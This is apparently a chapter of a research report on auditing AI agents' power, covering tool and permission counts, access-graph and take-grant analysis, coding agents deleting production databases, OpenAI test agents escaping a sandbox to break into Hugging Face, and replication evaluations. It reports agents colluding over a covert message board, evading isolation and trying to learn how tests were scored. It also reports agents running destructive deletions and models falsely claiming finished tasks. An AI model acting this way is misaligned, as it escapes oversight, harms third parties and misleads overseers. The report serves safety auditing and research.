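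P log₂ (P / (K/N)) + (1 − P) log₂ ((1 − P) / (1 − K/N))

gives a minimum for how many bits the outcomes reveal about the goal. With 32 goals, a 90% success rate and one goal coming true per stretch on average, the result is about 4 bits. If users succeed no more often than chance, it is zero.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend this measure for monitoring how much power people keep when they work through an AI system. The mathematics would apply equally to an AI agent and the goals its operators assign. The measure is also positive when success is well below chance, because outcomes that systematically avoid a goal still carry information about it. An investigator therefore has to report the success rate alongside the number of bits.

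## Counting the tools and permissions that agents are given

Empowerment and POWER both require a known set of actions. For a deployed agent, researchers must first find out what those actions are, and the easiest way to start is by looking at the tools and permissions the agent has been given. They can inspect one company's configuration files. They can also count tools across the market, because most of the leading agents now support the same standard for connecting to tools.

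### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model produces only text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions. Suppose the company's agent receives an instruction to pay an invoice. The harness sends the model this instruction with a list of tool definitions. The model replies with a short structured message that names a payment tool and gives the amount and the recipient's account. The harness passes the request to a program that holds the company's bank credentials, and that program contacts the bank. The harness then adds the bank's response to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness stops the cycle, for instance because the model has made too many calls.

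The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardizes the messages in this cycle. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) describe its three parts in *AgentBound*. The host is the application in which the agent runs, the client manages a connection, and the server is a program that offers one or more tools. A bank that writes one server can offer its tools to any agent that supports the protocol. Each tool's definition contains a name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs the tool accepts. The example in the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) is a weather tool that takes a city name or zip code. According to release notes from July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the protocol's main software development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month.

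A tool definition does not show how much authority the tool carries. As Shi and DiFranzo explain, tool definitions limit which actions a model can request, while credentials limit which resources those actions can change. Two companies that installed the same payment server would have identical lists of tools, even if one used a key to an account holding $500 and the other used a key to its main account.

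Servers that run on the user's own machine may also have privileges that their tools do not need. According to Bühler and colleagues, many such servers inherit the agent's operating-system privileges and run without isolation. A weather tool on an employee's laptop may therefore be able to read every file the employee can. Bühler and colleagues also reproduce the code of a malicious server that seems to look up places on Google Maps but sends its requests to another address without revealing this in its tool descriptions.

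The July 2026 version of the protocol makes it easier to record which tools an agent actually uses. Requests sent over the web must now include the tool's name in a header, so a company's gateway can count or block calls without reading the rest of the message. However, payment amounts are in the message body, so a $20 payment and a $20,000 payment would look the same in a log of headers.

### Stein's count of public tools

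In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute measures the action space of agents on a large scale. Stein searched for MCP servers on the code-sharing site GitHub and the MCP registry Smithery, and found 73,338 candidates. Stein then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to remove entries that were only documentation or unrelated code, and excluded servers that no GitHub user had starred or that did not clearly describe their tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, which developers had created between November 2024 and February 2026.

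The same model then classified each tool from its name, description and inputs. Perception tools access and read data, such as by querying a database. Reasoning tools analyse data or ideas, such as by doing a statistical calculation. Action tools change something outside the agent, such as by making a stock trade, and tools that run code also count as action tools.

Stein also labelled tools by generality. A narrow-purpose tool works in a constrained environment, such as one company's payment service. A general-purpose tool opens an unconstrained environment, such as the web or a computer's command line. All the tools on a server usually work in the same environment, so Stein gave each server a single label. For the company's agent, the scheme might produce these results:

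| Tool | Direct impact | Generality | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Perception | Narrow | How sensitive the messages are |
| Calculate an invoice total | Reasoning | Narrow | Whether anyone checks the total before paying |
| Make a payment | Action | Narrow | The transfer limit and the balance |
| Run a command | Action | General | The files and credentials that the command can use |

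To test the labels, 14 people with graduate degrees in machine learning each classified 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on direct impact in 81% of cases, and the six who judged generality agreed with it in 72%. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.7 for direct impact and 0.3 for generality. Stein's figures for action tools are therefore more reliable than those for general-purpose tools.

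Stein estimated the stakes of each tool from data about human jobs. O*NET, a database run by the US Department of Labor, lists 18,796 tasks that people do at work. That is too many for a model to consider at once, so for each tool Claude chose one of 12 broad categories, then a cluster within it, then a task within the cluster. Each task belongs to an occupation, which has a score from 0 to 100 based on O*NET's surveys of workers about how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and finances. Stein treated scores below 50 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high.

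### The shift from reading to acting

The number of public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, a 36-fold increase. Stein estimated how much people used them from downloads on NPM and PyPI, the standard registries for JavaScript and Python software. Monthly downloads of MCP servers grew from 80,000 to 14 million over the same period.

Action tools, which let an agent change things, accounted for 27% of this usage in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Action tools make up a smaller share of the tools published than of the tools installed. Only 36% of published tools are action tools, and about half only read data.

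At first, the growth came from tools for specific programs and, to a small extent, from tools that run code. Later, it came increasingly from tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. General-purpose servers rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of servers that could act. Perception tools remained mostly narrow. An agent that can change things therefore often has tools that set few limits on what it changes.

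Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service came next, with 18% of tools but only 5% of server downloads. Most action tools belonged to medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. Finance was the exception, with more action tools in high-stakes occupations than this pattern would predict. Elsewhere, tools for high-stakes occupations tended to cover the safer parts of the job. For example, medical tools processed images but did not authorize prescriptions.

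AI systems also help write these tools. Stein looked for traces of coding agents in each server's first month of development, such as a commit (a saved change to the code) that names an agent as co-author, or an agent's configuration file. The share of new servers with such traces rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude, mainly through Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, accounted for 69% of the servers with traces.

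Some of this rise may reflect AI use becoming easier to detect rather than more common. A programmer who copied code from a chatbot in early 2025 left no sign of it, whereas coding agents often add their names automatically. The method also misses a lot of AI use. In a sample of 197 repositories, a commercial detector judged that AI had written the introductory documentation of 85, and Stein's method found traces of a coding agent in only 24 of those. That comparison is imperfect, since someone can use a chatbot for the documentation and write the code by hand.

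The finding matters for effective power because an agent that can write a working tool may be able to expand the set of actions it can take. It would still need a harness that lets it install the tool and credentials for any service the tool uses. Stein's figures show that AI helps people publish tools, but they don't show that agents are extending their own access.

### A trial with financial authorities

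Stein's institute tried the method with UK financial authorities, as part of a collaboration with the Bank of England. The authorities wanted early signs of agents that make payments, especially in cryptocurrency, where transfers are hard to reverse and regulators have less oversight. Claude graded each server on a five-level scale. Level 0 servers have no payment function, and level 1 servers can only show information such as past invoices. Level 2 servers can create a payment request but can't execute it. Level 3 servers pay through a company such as Stripe or PayPal, and level 4 servers pay directly, as with a blockchain transfer. Six human validators agreed with Claude's grades in 83% of cases.

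The number of servers able to execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and Stein found a trend towards direct cryptocurrency payments. The increase in servers is about 34-fold, close to the 36-fold growth in all public tools. This suggests that payment tools are spreading along with tools in general, rather than because developers are turning to payments in particular. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools.

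The main benefit of this kind of monitoring is early warning. A cryptocurrency wallet server for the exchange Coinbase appeared on GitHub in January 2025, three months before the official version. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, while Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their chatbots in April and August 2025. But the count does not record actual payments. A regulator that wants to know how much money agents move would need records from banks, payment companies or agent developers. Stein recommends surveys, interviews and usage data for that later stage of monitoring.

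### Downloads, calls and private tools

A download shows that a person or an automated script installed a server, but not that an agent ever called its tools. Someone who sets up a coding agent on a new virtual machine every morning may produce a download each time, while a company that installs a server once and uses it all year produces only one. Stein accepts that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what companies rely on in routine work.

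The action share also depends on how Stein divides a server's downloads among its tools. Stein assumes that one installation equals one use of every tool on the server. For servers s, the share of action tools is therefore

Σ dₛaₛ / Σ dₛnₛ

where dₛ is the number of downloads, aₛ the number of action tools on the server and nₛ the number of all its tools. Suppose a payment server has two tools, both for action, and a database server has 20 tools that only read. If each has 1,000 downloads, the action share is 2,000 / 22,000, or about 9%, even though half the installations gave an agent the means to move money. If a developer splits one browser action into five separate tools, that server will count for more, although agents can do no more with it than before.

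Downloads are also very concentrated. On NPM, 13 servers account for 79% of all downloads, so mislabelling one could noticeably change the totals. The trend towards action may largely reflect the success of a few browser and desktop tools. This would still matter, because many agents would be using them, but it would not mean that agents in most industries had gained new ways to act.

Stein recorded the tools of older servers once, on 1 October 2025, and used that record for every month since each server appeared. If servers tend to add action tools over time, Stein's estimate of the early action share is too high, and the true increase was larger than Stein reports.

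Many tools are missing from the count. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures, and those figures leave out servers that run remotely and the ready-made connectors in chatbots. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says that Claude's directory lists more than 950 servers, which millions of people use every day. It also describes how to connect Claude to servers inside a company's private network. These private servers are likely to include the tools that matter most to an audit, such as those that change payroll records or customer accounts. Stein therefore presents the results as a lower bound on the actions available to agents.

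Smithery offers a check on this bias because it records how often people use its servers, including remote ones. IT tools made up about 80% of uses on Smithery, compared with 90% of downloads from the two registries, so the download figures lean somewhat towards programmers.

The stakes scores have a different weakness. They describe a person's whole job, so a tool that drafts a letter for a surgeon could get surgery's high score, while a tool that deletes a company's storage could get the medium score for systems administration. The survey answers also come from people who work under managers, procedures and professional rules that may not apply to an agent. The scores are useful for finding areas that deserve a closer look, but they can't show how much damage a particular tool could do, because that depends on the account or database it is connected to.

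Stein expects tool counts to become less informative about particular industries if general-purpose browser and computer tools keep spreading. An agent with a browser can use a bank's website without any payment tool, so a tool count would miss its access to money. Stein suggests tracking published "skills" instead, which are written workflows for using an agent's tools to do a specific job.

### What developers disclose about access

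A count of public tools covers the market but doesn't show which tools come with a given product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Of these, 12 were chat assistants with tools, 5 were browser agents and 13 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, but did not test the agents.

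The documents usually showed what kind of action each product could take. All five browser agents clicked, typed and navigated on web pages. Four agents edited files and ran terminal commands, and 8 of the 13 business platforms worked through connections to customer databases. Twenty of the 30 products supported MCP. The AI Agent Index website lists 12 of the 13 business platforms among them.

Limits on access were harder to find. Only 9 of the 30 products had documentation of a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains the effects of an agent's actions. For another 9, Staufer and colleagues found no documented guardrails of any kind. Of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 had no public information, compared with 227 of the 1,350 fields in the whole Index. Shi and DiFranzo found the same pattern in public documents about agents. A missing entry does not prove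 that a safeguard is missing, since a developer may keep the details private.

The products also differ in who decides on access. OpenAI runs ChatGPT Agent on its own virtual computer, where a terminal has limited network access, so OpenAI can describe much of the environment. HubSpot's Breeze platform lets each business customer configure its agents, which mostly act on internal databases and tools. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and customers can't inspect the underlying model. For platforms like this, Staufer and colleagues recorded the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up. An auditor can learn from that entry what a product allows, but needs the customer's settings to find out what access the customer has granted.

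### Ordinary errors with broad permissions

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company. PocketOS's customers are mainly car rental firms, which use its software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misreading of a routine task and records a 30-hour outage.

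The error began in staging, a test environment where a mistake should do little harm. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the damage spread because access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach from one environment into another. The hosting company, Railway, also allowed a single request to erase a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Crane considered these arrangements more important than the model's decision.

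Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, describes the same event from the host's side. The agent found a long-lived token on disk, which gave it more access than anyone had deliberately granted for the task. It then sent a deletion request to an older interface for automated scripts, which carried out the request immediately. Railway's web dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the same deletion. Railway later recovered the database and extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

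An inventory that listed only "can delete a storage volume" would have treated the dashboard and the older interface as equivalent, even though a deletion through the dashboard was recoverable and one through the older interface took a business offline. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that two action spaces can look equally expressive and still differ in how much damage they allow, how easily someone can inspect the actions, and whether anyone can reverse them. Railway's change reduced the agent's effective power without removing a tool or altering the model.

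In a similar accident in July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live production database during a freeze on code changes. Bühler and colleagues attribute the deletion to the agent's confusion over empty inputs and its access to the database. A programmer with read-only access who misread the same inputs would have caused no damage. Neither accident required unusual skill, so a better score on a programming benchmark would not have indicated how large the loss could be.

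Bühler and colleagues propose recording permissions directly. Their system, AgentBound, gives each MCP server a manifest, a file listing the files, networks and secrets the server may use, much as an Android app declares the permissions it needs. Separate software then blocks all other access, which adds about 0.6 milliseconds of delay on average. They generated manifests from the source code of the 296 most popular servers. They sent 96 of these manifests to the servers' developers for review, and those who replied judged 80.9% to be correct without changes.

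Such manifests would give an investigator a better inventory than tool descriptions do, because software enforces them and they cover what a server can access as well as what it advertises. They would still miss some of what mattered at PocketOS. A manifest can show that a server may contact the hosting company and use a certain token, but not that the token works in production as well as in testing, or that one request will delete the backups too. An investigator would have to get those facts from the hosting company's documentation or by running tests on a copy of the system.

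## What an agent can reach from the access it starts with

A list of granted permissions understates an agent's power because an agent can use one permission to gain another. At PocketOS, for example, the coding agent used a single token to get from a test environment to production data. To find what an agent can reach, an investigator has to trace the connections between accounts, machines and secrets.

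### Access as a graph

Investigators usually trace these connections with a graph, a set of points joined by edges. Each point stands for something an agent could control, such as an account, a machine or a password. An edge from X to Y means whoever controls X can come to control Y. In Song and colleagues' login experiment, for example, an edge would run from the page that held the password to the administration site. The investigator marks every point the agent was given access to, then marks every point that an edge leads to from a marked one, and repeats this second step until there are no new points to mark. A computer has to follow each edge only once, so the calculation is fast even for a very large graph.

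Suppose that five edges lead further from the mailbox, repository and payment account of the company's agent:

- mailbox → accounting system
- repository → test server
- test server → hosting account
- hosting account → customer database
- hosting account → backups

The company has granted three things, but the agent can reach eight. Four of the five additions come from the repository alone. Now suppose the company removes the edge from the test server to the hosting account, by making sure that nothing on the test server works anywhere else. The reachable set shrinks to five. If the mailbox also gives access to the hosting account, however, removing that edge makes no difference to the total:

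| Round | All five edges | Without test server → hosting account | Without that edge, but with mailbox → hosting account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | Mailbox, repository, payment account | Mailbox, repository, payment account | Mailbox, repository, payment account |
| 1 | Accounting system, test server | Accounting system, test server | Accounting system, test server, hosting account |
| 2 | Hosting account | Nothing new | Customer database, backups |
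| 3 | Customer database, backups | | Nothing new |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 8 |

The value of removing an edge therefore depends on which other routes exist. The smallest number of edges someone must remove to cut off a point equals the largest number of routes to it that share no edge. If the agent can reach the hosting account from both the test server and the mailbox, the company has to close both routes.

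Some steps need two things at once, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. A single edge can't represent this, but the same procedure still works if the investigator writes a rule that marks the account only when the agent controls both. The procedure becomes unreliable when the agent's actions can change the rules, for instance by creating new accounts and giving them new rights.

### Why no general method exists

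Computer scientists studied this problem in the 1970s, when many people began to share computers. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a system as a table. Each row is for a subject, an active party such as a running program, and each column is for an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object.

Commands change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, a program that owns a file can give another program the right to read it. The "safety" question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could put a certain right in a cell that did not contain it before.

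Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system and starting table. They showed that such a table can simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject represents one cell of the tape and owns the next subject, which keeps the cells in order. Other rights record the symbols on the tape and the machine's current state. Each command carries out one step of the machine's program, and a particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that always answered the safety question correctly could therefore determine whether any given program will finish, which no algorithm can do.

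Real computers have limited storage, so the question is decidable for them in principle. But Harrison and colleagues show that it is still very hard even when no command can create anything, and the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the table. They found an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single operation, but they consider such systems unrealistic. In their own model of Unix, creating a file takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper, including one in a proof about single-operation systems, but neither overturns the main theorem.

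The theorem still allows an answer for a particular company. Harrison and colleagues compare it to a result about programming languages. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people can still prove that a particular language's grammar is unambiguous. They conclude that people verifying systems must work on restricted or individual cases.

### The take-grant model

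Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, presented a restricted case in the same year. In what became known as the take-grant model, the commands are the same for every system, and there are only four of them:

- Take: a subject with the "take" right over a point can copy any right which that point has.
- Grant: a subject with the "grant" right over a point can give it any right the subject has.
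- Create: a subject can create a new point and give itself any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up its rights over a point.

*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) sets out the conditions under which one party can ever obtain a given right over another. An algorithm can check these conditions in time proportional to the number of points and edges in the graph, even though subjects can create as many new points as they like.

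The algorithm is fast because it doesn't need to try sequences of commands. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* explains that the direction of a "take" or "grant" edge between two cooperating subjects doesn't matter. If one can take rights from the other, rights can also flow the opposite way through a new point that one of them creates. A group of subjects joined by such edges is called an island, and every member can obtain any right that another member has. The algorithm therefore needs to find only the islands and certain paths that connect them to each other and to the right in question.

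This analysis assumes that everyone cooperates, which is too pessimistic for most companies. Snyder therefore also defines theft, in which a subject obtains a right that none of its original holders gives away. A holder may still help unknowingly by handing over another right that makes the theft possible. Snyder also shows how to calculate the smallest number of subjects who must act for a right to reach a new holder. For the company's agent, this number would separate rights it can obtain alone from those that require the help of, say, three employees.

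Information can also spread without any transfer of rights. If one program can write to a file that another can read, the first can send messages to the second, even though neither has gained any right over the other. Bishop adds rules for such flows to the model, so an investigator can look for ways to communicate as well as ways to gain control.

The take-grant model is simpler than any modern company's systems. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* used an extended version of the model to look for security weaknesses in an existing computer system, and concluded that the model can be used to find flaws in real systems with the right extensions.

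### What the theory means for an auditor

No tool can give a correct answer for every possible deployment, so an auditor has to simplify. It is safer to use a model that allows every step the real system allows, and perhaps some extra ones, because anything unreachable in that model is also unreachable in the real system. The extra steps produce some false alarms. For example, an auditor can treat every right as permanent once the agent has gained it, as long as no step depends on a right being absent. Leaving out real steps is more dangerous, because the auditor may wrongly conclude that the agent can't reach the customer database.

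The auditor also has to decide whom to trust. An administrator can give anyone any right, so if the graph includes the administrator as a possible accomplice, everything will be reachable. Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting reliable subjects before asking the safety question. For the company's agent, it may be reasonable to delete the administrator but keep an employee who approves requests without reading them.

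Approving each system separately is not enough. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) considers networks of computers that have each passed a security assessment. An opponent may still be able to pass data improperly through the connections between them, without defeating any machine rated highly enough to be judged safe for that flow.

A correct analysis of the model may not hold for the real system. Bishop calls a model "safe" if no forbidden transfer is possible in it, and a real system "secure" if it correctly implements a safe model. Correct implementation is hard to demonstrate, so analyses of safety are far more common than proofs of security.

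### Damage potential and effort

A reachable set treats a customer database and an empty folder alike. It also treats an edge that takes a minute to follow like one that takes a month. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System’s Attack Surface*, offer a way to weight such differences. A system's attack surface is the set of resources that an attacker can use to send data into the system or get data out of it. These resources are the program's methods (the functions it can perform), its communication channels, and stored data that both the program and the attacker can access. Each resource contributes

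damage potential / effort

to the measurement. Damage potential is the harm that an attacker could do to the system by using the resource. For a method, Manadhata and Wing estimate it from the privileges with which the method runs. Effort is the work of acquiring the access rights needed to use the resource. They add up the contributions separately for methods, channels and data, which gives three totals.

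Suppose a payment system has two methods. Making a payment has a damage potential of 10 and an effort of 2, so it contributes 5. Viewing past invoices has a damage potential of 2 and an effort of 1, so it contributes 2, and the total is 7. If the company then requires a manager's login for payments, which raises the effort to 5, the payment method contributes 2 and the total falls to 4.

The scores are a matter of judgement, so the totals have no absolute meaning. Manadhata and Wing compare only similar systems, such as two versions of the same server software, and they count technical harm rather than financial loss. They built on an earlier, less formal method by Michael Howard of Microsoft, which Howard and two colleagues applied to seven versions of Windows. Windows Server 2003 had the smallest attack surface, which was consistent with how vulnerable the versions were, relative to each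 other, to computer worms of the time. This supports the idea only modestly, because Howard's team chose the weights from their own knowledge of Windows.

### How capability enters the calculation

Manadhata and Wing deliberately leave out the attacker's skill and resources. Their effort term depends on the access rights needed to use each part of the system, so it is the same for a beginner and an expert. This suits a software developer who wants to know whether a new version is more exposed than the last one. It works less well for auditing an AI agent, because the effort term would stay the same if a company gave the agent a better model without changing its access rights.

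Their ratio can be extended by making effort depend on the agent:

contribution of r = d(r) / e(r, C)

Here d(r) is the damage potential of resource r, and e(r, C) is the effort, measured for example in hours of work, that an agent of capability C needs to gain use of r. A more capable agent finds a route sooner and makes fewer mistakes, so the effort falls and the resource's contribution rises, while its damage potential stays the same.

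What an agent can reach in the graph also depends on how fast it works. Suppose that, for the company's current model, the step from the test server to the hosting account takes 10 hours of work, the step from the mailbox to the accounting system takes 2, and each of the other three steps takes 1. Reaching the hosting account then takes 11 hours in total, and reaching the customer database or the backups takes 12. An agent that can spend at most five hours on any one target can reach only the test server and the accounting system, which gives it five items including the three it was granted. If a new model works ten times as fast and the company leaves all permissions unchanged, the hosting account takes 1.1 hours and the database and backups take 1.2 hours each, so the agent can reach all eight items. The hosting account's ratio of damage to effort also rises tenfold.

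A better model would make only some of the steps to further access easier. It may find a forgotten password much faster, but it can't shorten a compulsory 48-hour wait or press a button on a security key in someone's pocket. An auditor who expects the company to upgrade its model should therefore look for steps that are blocked only by the agent's lack of skill or time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

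In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks, without the safeguards it applies to public products. It believed the agents could not reach the internet or communicate with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the sandbox meant to isolate them.

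Both parts of that belief were wrong. The agents had access to a shared internal service for installing software. They used it as a message board and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored so that they could get passing scores on tasks they could not solve. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. These figures are approximate. Some communication was missing from METR's data, and the investigators relied heavily on AI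 agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse the transcripts.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models or datasets. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

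A graph based on OpenAI's intentions would have had no edges between agents or to the internet. But every agent could use the same service. If 1,200 agents can all write to and read from one place, any two of them can communicate, which makes 719,400 possible pairs. METR notes that posting on the message board required only the minimal permissions needed to install software, and that the service was not designed to keep its users apart. With a record of who could write to the service and who could read from it, an auditor could have used Bishop's rules for information flow to find this channel.

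The route to the internet was harder to foresee because it depended on flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. In Bishop's terms, a model of the sandbox could have been safe while the sandbox itself was not secure. Another link depended on login credentials that Hugging Face users had mistakenly left exposed in public, which one agent found and shared with the other agents. No inspection of OpenAI's own systems would have revealed that link.

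The message board also changed what each agent could reach. OpenAI writes that the agents pooled their work and computing power across separate tests and got well beyond what any one of them might have achieved alone. A credential that one agent found was available to all, so the group resembled an island in the take-grant model. A company that runs many copies of an agent should therefore work out what the whole group can reach.

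Most of the agents' attempts failed. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the attack involved some 17,600 actions and that most of them went nowhere. A high failure rate is little protection against an agent that can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

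1 − (1 − q)^k

With a success rate of one in a thousand, a single attempt almost always fails, but 1,000 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent can learn from its failures and a defender can block a method after noticing it. Hugging Face similarly concluded from the attack that AI agents let an attacker test far more paths and replace failed ones much faster. This is evidence that capable agents lower the effort term, although nobody has measured by how much.

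OpenAI had some warning, because one of its teams saw agents posting messages and reaching the internet in late May. In early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, the security team blocked one known route and rebuilt the shared service, which also erased the message board. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. As in the last column of the table, closing one route did not change what the agents could reach. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI learned of the break-in only about a week after it happened.

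The access agents can reach limits what they can do, but their propensities determine how much of that access they use. Some agents read the message board and refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". OpenAI later found that models' propensity to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests could fall more than 100-fold when the tests used the harness and instructions from the public version of ChatGPT. Those changes make an attack less likely but do not remove the agents' routes to further access.

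The incident happened in a test with reduced safeguards, so it does not show how often agents in ordinary products would attempt something similar. Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also reported similar unplanned escapes, according to The Standard's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*.

OpenAI has since built controls intended to prevent a single compromised service from giving access, on its own, to the internet or to other internal networks. On a graph, this means every such route has to cross at least two barriers. The company is also investing in having its own models continuously test those barriers with simulated attacks, which could reveal edges its engineers did not know about.

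## Tests of whether AI systems can gain money, computing power and copies of themselves

An agent with money can reach beyond its existing accounts and credentials by opening new accounts, hiring people and renting servers to run more copies of itself. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether AI systems can gain such resources without help. The best agents now make a profit with simulated suppliers and customers, but they have mostly lost money with real ones.

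### The 2023 tests

In 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, tested language models for what they called "autonomous replication and adaptation". They worked in the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR. By their definition, a system has this capability to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

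- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by committing cybercrime
- turn that income, or anything else it has, into extra computing power
- set up its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its harness on other machines, and improve itself
- notice that a plan is failing and switch to a different one

Kinniment and colleagues chose these abilities because a system that had them all would be much harder to assess. An assessor can usually assume that a system has only the hardware and time that its operators give it. If the system can pay for its own copies, the assessor has to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over several years, such as training better successors or carrying out crude frauds on a huge scale. The definition does not require a system to steal its weights from its developer, because the researchers wanted a threshold that would still be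 useful if someone else leaked the weights.

The researchers set 12 tasks that they considered easier than replicating in the real world. The easiest was to search a computer's files for a password. Others were to create a Bitcoin wallet, install an open model on a rented server and obtain a volunteer's university login by phishing. Three agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and one built on Anthropic's Claude attempted each task. They completed only the easiest tasks.

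The phishing attempt took more than a hundred actions. The agent researched a different person with the same name as the volunteer, then made an unconvincing copy of the university's login page. When it tried to host the page, a security check stopped it at one hosting company, and it got stuck clicking the wrong part of another company's site. In a different task, an agent had to make sure its own program would always restart. While testing its solution, it issued a command that would have shut the agent down if its real program had been running on that machine.

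Human overseers helped the agents in ways that affect how to interpret the results. They intercepted the phishing emails and would have played the student. When an agent refused to continue, they rewrote the refusal, because they wanted to measure ability rather than willingness. The agents often failed to sign up for online services, which would have been one of their main obstacles outside the tests, so the overseers supplied account credentials for most tasks.

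Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the four agents were far from able to replicate, but warned that other agents built on the same models might do better. The public version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI had trained it further to be helpful and harmless, not to be better at replicating. The researchers also thought their tests could not rule out that the next generation of models would be able to replicate.

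### RepliBench

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a larger set of tests that divides replication into four parts: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money and computing power, installing copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running without coming back under human control. AISI identified these parts by adapting fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to work out how an accident could happen. It started with the final event, listed what would have to happen first, and broke down each item until it reached something it could test. This produced 20 families of tasks. AISI's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 86 in one place and 65 in another.

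In one family of tasks, the agent has to sign up for a cloud computing account, which includes passing simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to copy model weights to an outside server despite security measures. In a third, it has to produce a fake identity card and a matching selfie for a simple "know your customer" check, like those financial companies use to confirm a new customer's identity.

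The best of the seven models AISI tested scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 on the hardest version of each. These scores are "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in only about 7% of them scores 50%. The five best models were consistently good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies and keep them running. All the models failed the identity check, often because they tried to draw the card from simple shapes. AISI expected later models to do much better on this check because image generation had improved since the tests.

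A low score may understate what a model can do, because some failures reflected the model's tendencies rather than its abilities. Models sometimes reported finishing a task when they had taken no action, or identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue.

AISI concludes that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself. This holds only if every task is necessary, meaning that no other route to replication avoids it. Passing the identity check isn't necessary, because an agent could pay in cryptocurrency, break into someone else's machine or persuade a person to open an account for it.

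AISI accepts that success on every component would not prove that a model can replicate itself. If four stages were independent, an agent with a 60% chance of completing each would complete all four only 13% of the time.

Success rates on these tests rose quickly for models released between 2023 and 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing and maintaining copies. AISI considered them unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing.

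### Copying a model from machine to machine

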